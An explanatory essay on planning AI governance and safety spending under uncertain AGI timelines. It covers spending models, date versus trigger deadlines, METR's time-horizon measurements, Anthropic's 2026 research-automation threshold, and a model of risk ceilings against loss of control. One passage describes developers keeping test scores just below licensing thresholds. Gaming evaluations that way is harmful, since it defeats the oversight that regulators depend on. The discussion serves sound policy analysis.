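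Ord concedes another reason to discount projects that pay off later. Safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, and the advantage this gives to immediate projects can be larger than the loss from slower projects arriving too late.

Ord's examples of successful slow projects come from his own career. In 2009 he co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members give part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined. He started writing *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, while worried that AGI was too close, and he now often meets people who began working on those threats after reading it. These cases show that slow projects can achieve a great deal, but they are poor evidence of how likely that is, because Ord chose them knowing that they had worked and that AGI had not arrived in the meantime.

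Wiblin's summary of the interview also lists choosing the plan with the least regret as a common mistake. People imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made years of their work obsolete, so they choose quick projects. In the two-by-two example, the early plan scores at most 4 points less than the late plan, while the late plan can score 8 less than the early one. A planner who wants to minimize the worst regret therefore picks the early plan, however unlikely early arrival is. If early arrival had only a 5% chance, the early plan's expected score would be 6.2, compared with 9.6 for the late plan.

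### A model of spending from 2022

Cook and Corlouer treat hedging as a question of how much to spend each year. In their model, one funder controls all the money for reducing risk from AGI, about $4 billion. Unspent money grows at 20% a year at first, and the rate falls towards 8.5% over ten years. The funder can spend on research or on influence over AI developers, both of which have diminishing returns. Doubling a year's spending produces only 23% more research, or 15% more influence.

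Research and influence together make up preparedness, S. If AGI arrives when preparedness is S, the chance that it goes well is

1 / (1 + e^(−l × (S − S₀)))

This is an S-shaped curve. Small amounts of preparation achieve almost nothing, then each addition helps a lot, and eventually more adds little. S₀ is the amount that gives a 50% chance of success, and l sets how steep the curve is. The model multiplies the chance of success at each date by the probability that AGI arrives then, discounts later dates by 2% per year, and sums the results. A computer then searches for the spending path with the highest total.

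The next table shows average yearly spending up to 2030 as a share of the money available. "Easy", "medium" and "hard" mean a 25%, 10% and 4% chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022. Ranges appear where the text gives conflicting figures.

| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

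At the time, funders spent at most 3% a year. Almost every version of the model favoured spending more, even with a median of 2050, so donors did not need to settle the date to know whether to spend faster or slower. A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is close, but for saving if AGI is far off, so that the funder can later afford to reach the steep part of the curve.

The table assumes that the funder knows the difficulty and the forecast. In November 2022, Cook reran the model with ranges for nearly all the inputs. The best constant rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These figures are closer to a hedge than the table is, but they come from few simulations, and a rate that has to last indefinitely can never be as high as 35%.

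### What a wrong forecast costs

Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, asked how much a funder loses by being certain of the wrong forecast. Cook compared a forecast whose median was 2027 with the Metaculus forecast at the time, whose median was 2039.

According to Cook's summary, a funder who was nearly certain of the later forecast and switched to the earlier one would do 40% better by changing its spending to match. For a switch the other way, the gain would be 20%. In the worked cases, these gains are 35% and 20% in the model of money, and 45% and 18% in a second model, which covers the community's people and skills. The 40% therefore seems to be a round figure for 35% and 45%.

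It is less clear which mistake is worse. Cook writes in the analysis that the gains are greatest for funders who are wrongly confident of early arrival, but the opposite appears in the summary. It is safer to conclude only that a funder certain of the wrong forecast gets between 69% and 85% of what it could have had.

Planners who are already unsure lose much less. A funder who gives each forecast about equal weight gains very little by moving from 40% to 60% confidence in one of them. An equal mixture of the two forecasts has a median of 2030, much closer to 2027 than to 2039, because the early forecast concentrates its probability in a few years. Cook was less confident in these results than in the earlier ones.

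Both models are now out of date. More than half of the $32.3 billion that Cook and Corlouer counted as the effective altruism community's wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed weeks after they published. Funding prospects have since changed again. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away $112 billion, and spending 5% of that each year would come to $5.6 billion. That is about fifteen times the model's figure for all spending on AI risk up to 2022, although only part of the pledge is likely to go to AI safety.

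A percentage of wealth is now a poor guide to spending. The 2022 model assumes that the rate of diminishing returns never changes, which fits badly with Forethought's point that safety groups could not spend all their money in time if AI arrives soon. Forecasts have also moved earlier since then. The model's earliest case had a median of 2030, and the latest forecast by Lifland and colleagues is about two years earlier.

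Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was that it leaves out research funded by anyone else, especially if AGI is far off. For a government, the more serious weakness may be its assumption that spending cannot change when AGI arrives, because the main purpose of a treaty or a slowdown is to delay it.

### Which measures depend on the date?

*Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated* (Brundage, 2022) argued that better forecasts are less useful than they seem because the right actions are mostly the same across a wide range of dates. *Enough about AI timelines* turns this idea into a test. If every new forecast changes a plan, the plan may depend too much on the assumptions behind the forecast.

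A commenter on *AGI timelines are mostly not strategically relevant* made an exception for measures such as buying up chips or chip companies, which depend on the date only if AGI may be less than about five years away. That exception matters much more now. The invented forecaster gives a 42% chance of arrival within five years, so measures that depend on the date are now worth considering.

Brundage later partly changed his mind. He still thought that many of the right policies did not depend on the exact date, but also that most policymakers would not act unless they felt the situation was urgent, as the neglected warnings before COVID had shown. This is a reason to forecast well and explain the forecast, but it does not change how useful a particular measure is.

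Sarma and colleagues divide policies in a similar way. Some are worthwhile whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a technology nobody now expects. These include technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track trends, and forums for international coordination. They remain useful because they build institutions and do not depend on a particular kind of AI. Other policies make sense only for certain arrival dates. Strict near-term safety requirements depend on early arrival, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs depends on disruption taking years.

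The next table applies the same test to specific measures. Its entries are judgements.

| Measure | If AI arrives by 2029 | If AI arrives in the mid-2030s or later | How much the date matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing staff and laboratories | Useful if they open in time | Useful, with new tests | Little |
| Better computer security and pandemic defences | Useful | Useful | Little |
| Systems for paying laid-off workers | Useful if they exist | Useful, with time to improve them | Some |
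| Safety rules inside today's leading companies | Very useful | Weak if other companies take the lead | A lot |
| Strict licensing | Useful if it passes in time | Years of cost before it is needed | A lot |
| Limits on chip sales to China | May keep a rival behind | May have helped the rival build its own industry | A lot, and may do harm |
| Treaty on superintelligence | Probably too late | Possibly the most useful measure | A lot |

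In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further. They prefer making society more resilient to accidents and misuse over trying to keep powerful AI out of most people's hands. Sarma and colleagues draw on the essay to argue that whether a new AI ability helps attackers more than defenders depends on practical barriers as well as on the ability itself. A government can raise those barriers without knowing when powerful AI will arrive, for instance by making hospitals replace insecure software. Resilience is therefore a good hedge against misuse, but a weaker one against an AI that could get around any barrier people have built, the case treaty supporters worry about most.

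A measure that is worthwhile whenever AI arrives can still be finished too late. Sarma and colleagues warn that many of their preparations may not mature in time if AI arrives by 2029, and recommend starting now with the ones that governments can carry out fastest. Brundage's argument may be enough to decide whether to build a testing laboratory, but the forecast still affects how much to pay to open it a year sooner.

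### When splitting effort fails

The S-shaped curve in the spending model shows why splitting effort between early and late arrival can be worse than preparing for only one. Suppose the two are equally likely, each needs its own preparation, and a ministry has ten units of effort. With l set to 1, the chance of success depends on how much preparation each case needs for a 50% chance.

| Effort needed for even odds in each case | All ten units on one case | Five units on each |
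|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 52% | 88% |
| 5 units | 50% | 50% |
| 8 units | 44% | 5% |

If three units of effort are enough for even odds of success in each case, the ministry does much better by putting five units into each than by putting everything into one. If even odds take eight units, five on each achieve almost nothing, and the ministry should put everything into one case. When the cases are equally likely, the ministry should split its effort if half of it gives better than even odds in each.

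Many governance measures don't work well below a minimum size. An inspectorate with half the staff it needs may be unable to finish even one examination before a model's release. If the inspectorate needs 60 people, a treaty team needs 80 and the ministry has 100, an even split leaves both teams too small. The ministry should fill one team first. If it chooses the inspectorate, the other 40 people can do the parts of the treaty work that are useful on their own.

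A bill also needs a minimum amount of support, because a legislature either passes it or doesn't. A minister with enough support to win one difficult vote gains nothing by splitting that support between an emergency-powers bill and a licensing bill if both then fail.

Cook and Corlouer's figures suggest that the problem is less severe for the safety community as a whole. In their standard case, halving the starting money cuts the discounted chance of success from 32% to 22%, so the first half does more good than the second. This supports Ord's advice to hedge across a large community and let its members specialise. A small ministry or a campaign group with five staff may be too small to hedge, but it can still add to a national hedge by covering the case that other organisations have neglected, if it is big enough to make a difference there.

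## Should a governance deadline be a date or a trigger?

A law can start a measure when a trigger occurs, meaning an observable event such as an AI system passing a stated test, rather than in a named year. If progress speeds up, the measure starts sooner, and if progress stalls, the government does not pay for inspectors it does not yet need. Legislators also do not have to amend the law each time the forecasts change.

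In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers: AI that can complete several-week software projects without human help, and the automation of more than half of AI research. Either should lead officials to revise plans that assume advanced AI will arrive late.

Different types of policy need different types of evidence as triggers. Security and safety rules should respond to what AI systems can do in tests before anyone sells them, so officials need access to unreleased models. Help for workers can wait for evidence from job losses, wages and productivity, if the payment systems already exist.

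Sarma and colleagues advise against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered tests designed to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. This is weak evidence against legal triggers, because no law depended on those milestones, but it shows how easily a threshold can turn out to mean less than people expected. In 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects on which human experts score about 90%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. If a licensing law written in 2020 had set its trigger at 85%, GPT-4 would have met it while still far from able to do those experts' jobs.

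### Choosing the threshold

A trigger has to fire early enough to leave time to put the measure in place before the danger begins. Suppose a measure takes two years to put in place, and the danger begins when AI can complete software tasks that take a skilled person about 2,000 hours, or a year of work. METR first estimated that this time horizon doubled every seven months, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*. At that rate, the horizon grows about elevenfold in two years, so the trigger should be set at about 190 hours. At METR's latest rate, a doubling every 3.6 months, it grows about a hundredfold, so the trigger should be set at about 20 hours, which public models have already passed.

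If a legislature had chosen 190 hours based on the old estimate, the new rate would leave only about a year between the trigger and the danger, and the measure would be a year late.

Planners don't know the future doubling time, so with a trigger, as with a date, they have to decide how much risk of being late to accept. Suppose they give a 25% chance to a doubling time of three months, 50% to four months and 25% to six months. The table shows when the measure would be ready under three triggers. One unit of cost is the cost of being ready one month early.

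| Trigger | 3-month doubling | 4-month doubling | 6-month doubling | Cost if lateness is as bad as earliness | 4 times as bad | 9 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | on time | 8 months early | 24 months early | 10 | 10 | **10** |
| 32 hours | 6 months late | on time | 12 months early | **4.5** | **9** | 16.5 |
| 128 hours | 12 months late | 8 months late | on time | 7 | 28 | 63 |

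A low threshold can make the government bear the burden of a measure long before it needs one, while a high threshold may not trigger the measure in time. The 8-hour trigger is the best choice if being a month late is more than about 4.7 times as bad as being a month early. At METR's latest rate, the 32-hour trigger would fire within about a month.

Even so, a trigger does better than a date in this example. Suppose the legislature had acted when the horizon was one hour, with the same three possible doubling times. If lateness and earliness were equally bad, the best fixed date would have led to a loss of 8.25 units, compared with 4.5 for the best trigger. If lateness were nine times as bad as earliness, the losses would have been 13.75 and 10. A trigger that used the measured growth rate as well as the horizon could do better still if past growth predicted future growth, but the fall in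 the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 is a reason to doubt that it would.

Much of the remaining error comes from the long lead time. If the measure took six months instead of two years, with thresholds raised to match, every error in the table would be a quarter as large. Triggers therefore work best for steps that a government can take quickly, such as switching on reporting duties for which it already has staff and forms.

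### Anthropic's threshold in 2026

The closest thing to a real test of a trigger came from a company's voluntary policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI that automates research. Under the July version, Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also counts it as met if the company observes or expects two years' worth of progress at the earlier rate in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the speedup.

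Anthropic and its outside evaluators disagreed for months about whether this had happened. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for missing the possibility that AI was already speeding up research substantially. In August, Anthropic's public report put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version included the view that the speed-up was plausibly above two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

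In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in its study, read the study's findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* as evidence that the company had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

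The word "expects" was useful because it let the company act before the evidence was complete. But an expectation is a forecast, and the definition does not specify how likely a doubling must be to count as expected. One executive might declare the threshold met at a 20% chance and another only at 60%. Whoever reads the indicator therefore chooses the percentile, rather than the legislature choosing it when it sets a deadline.

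The measurements could not settle the matter either. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 in Anthropic's test scores, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. A threshold of two lies inside the interval for Anthropic, so careful people could disagree about whether it had been crossed. If the July models had crossed the threshold, the announcement came almost four months late, and METR's time horizon would have roughly doubled in that time.

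The response was also up to Anthropic. The policy lists plans for this stage, including stronger security, logs of all critical development work and outside review of risk reports, but it does not require the company to stop training. Under an earlier version, Anthropic would stop training if a model reached a certain level, unless it could be certain the model would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026, partly because competitors would carry on without it. It published five versions of the policy between February and July.

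*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, points out that the company could always revise the policy, including its main commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI thought it better to be honest about such limits than to leave in place promises the company would break, though it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. A legislated trigger would be harder for a company to rewrite, but foreign competitors would still be free to continue.

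### Who can see the trigger fire?

Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that outsiders could not check its conclusions. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations even to people who could see it. A regulator would need the same access as METR and the legal power to keep it.

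Public models would be a poor substitute for unreleased ones. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that someone who looked only at released models could make a case that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models rules out that interpretation. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full evidence.

Even with access, evaluators still have to decide what to test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that AI R&D abilities are becoming harder to measure. The latest tests include open-ended tasks and longer tasks for which METR had to estimate how much time people would need. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design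 new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

RAND's software trigger is set at two weeks of full-time work, or 80 hours. Public models would reach that in about May 2027 at METR's latest rate, so the trigger could fire while AI was still poor at choosing research directions. RAND's other trigger, half of AI research, depends on how officials count. It may fire early if they count lines of code, or very late if they count decisions about what to investigate.

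A law would also change how companies treat the test. Sarma and colleagues describe companies tuning models to score well on public rankings, but a company that would face licensing above a certain score would have an incentive to score just below it. Officials should therefore keep some test questions secret and use several indicators. Sarma and colleagues recommend combining imperfect signals such as time horizons, private tests and researchers' own assessments of how much AI helps them.

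### A limit that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) examines what kind of rule works best when a company may know more than its regulator. In its model, the company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and cannot reverse the decision. People learn about the technology's dangers both by using more of it and as time passes. The company may also gain more from success, or suffer less from harm, than society does.

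An adaptive speed limit combines a date with a trigger. It caps how far a company may go by each date, and the regulator moves the cap as evidence arrives. The regulator sets each cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology directly with its own information.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule has a better worst case across all the ways the company might learn and all the preferences of this kind it might have. A company stays below the cap because it has learned something worrying or wants to keep the option of holding back later. Society has even more reason to value that caution, since the company is more willing to take risks. The regulator therefore loses nothing by letting the company go slower.

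They also prove that, with a finite number of technology levels, this is the only such rule that is time-consistent, meaning the regulator never reaches a point where it would clearly do better by abandoning the rule. A trigger tied to an extreme response may fail this test, because the regulator may no longer want to carry out that response when the trigger fires. Anthropic's abandoned pledge to stop training looks similar, but the model has only one company, so it does not cover competition, which Anthropic gave as a reason for abandoning the pledge.

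The proofs do not establish where the cap should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave that question, and who should enforce the cap, to democratic debate. They also say the 2023 call for a pause seems premature in hindsight.

### Promising both safety and speed

A government may want to promise that AI development will be safe and that it will not fall far behind schedule. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan examines when it can keep both promises. A ceiling limits the monthly hazard of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of control over AI. A deadline limits how many months late any AI milestone may arrive, because a rival country might otherwise overtake the government's own.

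In the numerical scenario, the deadline allows 30 months, 12 more than Gan's 18-month step to AI that beats top experts. The ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month, or roughly a 5% monthly chance of catastrophe. Without any safety research, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it about 5.8 times. If all chips were used for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole task about 17.2 months, which is within the 30 available. But if safety research were less than 57% (17.2 / 30) as productive as Gan assumes, no rule could meet both the deadline and the ceiling.

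Keeping them also requires some computing power for development. Gan's solution is to spend the first 12 months entirely on safety research, then develop AI at the original pace. Computing power quadruples in that year, so development then needs an eighth of the chips instead of half, and safety research can use the rest. This works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. Between 57% and 69%, Gan does not know whether any plan would work.

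At 69%, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% in the scenario's full-speed case. Customers would get no service from these chips until month 30 and would lose 13% of the value of five years of service. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the assumed level, a different plan would reduce that loss to 4.1%.

If safety research is less productive than expected, the regulator cannot keep both the dates and the level of danger fixed. The ceiling delays development by 25 months if safety research is half as productive as assumed, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A rule that fixes how companies divide their computing power keeps the dates but lets the danger vary. If safety research achieved nothing, one such rule in the scenario would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because companies would spend longer running dangerous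 models.

The scenario also shows why a trigger should not wait until the danger arrives. If development runs at full speed, three quarters of the hazard comes in the last three months. A 12-month pause that starts on the first day, with the freed computing power going to safety research, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. A late pause can make things worse, because companies' existing models are already dangerous and little development remains for new safety research to make safer. If safety research stays at its usual level, pausing makes things worse from about month 16.

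These numbers are judgements, as Gan says. The 18 months, the 75% and the year's lead come from an example by the AI Futures Project. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard, so Gan chose the productivity that makes a 12-month pause cut the risk to 40%, the project's figure for a system of outside risk assessment. The 57% and 69% stay the same if the full-speed risk is 25%, 10% or 5%, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. The result that a regulator needs a lower bound on the productivity of safety research does not depend on the scenario's figures.

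### How London plans for the sea

Engineers in London have combined dates with triggers for more than a decade. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates, has protected the city from storm surges since the early 1980s. Nobody knows how fast the sea will rise, and replacing the barrier would take decades. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, therefore published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012.

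The plan sets dates for the main works, based on a central estimate of sea-level rise. The agency also monitors ten indicators, including sea level, river flow, the condition of the flood defences and building on land that could flood. It reviews them every five years and does a full review every ten. Each option protects against a limited rise in sea level, so if the sea rises faster than expected, planners bring forward the date for deciding on the next option so that there is enough time to build it.

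The 2023 update, after the first full review, moved the date for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. It also set deadlines of 2040 for choosing what to do about the barrier and 2070 for having the chosen scheme in place. The indicators inform a scheduled review, at which officials can change the dates, but do not start construction automatically. Sarma and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI.

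AI planners have a harder job than flood planners because AI test results, unlike tide gauge readings, may be private or deliberately kept below a threshold. Sea level also changes little between reviews. A five-year review interval is a sixth of the barrier's 30-year lead time. With a two-year lead time, the same proportion would mean a review every four months.

### A backstop date and a trigger

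A governance deadline can combine a date and a trigger. A licensing law could take effect on a fixed backstop date, or earlier if a trigger is met. The trigger lets the law apply sooner if AI advances faster than forecast. The backstop date means the law still takes effect if the trigger fails because a company hides the evidence, a test stops working or officials cannot agree on what the evidence means.

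In the earlier example, the legislature acts when the time horizon is one hour, lateness is four times as bad as earliness, and the measure has a two-year lead time. Suppose the 8-hour trigger has a 20% chance of never firing, in which case the measure would never arrive without a backstop. The best fixed date alone is 33 months away and gives a loss of 13.75 units, while the trigger with a backstop at 42 months gives a loss of 11.2. A fairly reliable trigger therefore lets the legislature set a later date than it otherwise would. If the trigger failed between half and three quarters of the time, the best backstop would be 36 months away. If it failed more often than that, the best backstop would be 33 months away, the same as the best fixed date alone.

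Legislators can further reduce the harm from a wrong guess about the speed of progress by starting the slow work on a fixed schedule, regardless of the indicators. They can hire inspectors, write the technical standards and give a testing body access to unreleased models, leaving only the final legal step to the trigger. This shortens the lead time the trigger has to cover.

The trigger should be able to move the deadline earlier but not later. If a low reading on the indicator could postpone the deadline, a company that hid its best model would gain time. Legislators could still vote for a delay, as the EU's did for the high-risk rules in the AI Act, but they would have to do so openly. The law should also name who decides that the trigger has been met and what probability is enough, so that those questions are settled before a company reports that its models may soon reach the threshold.
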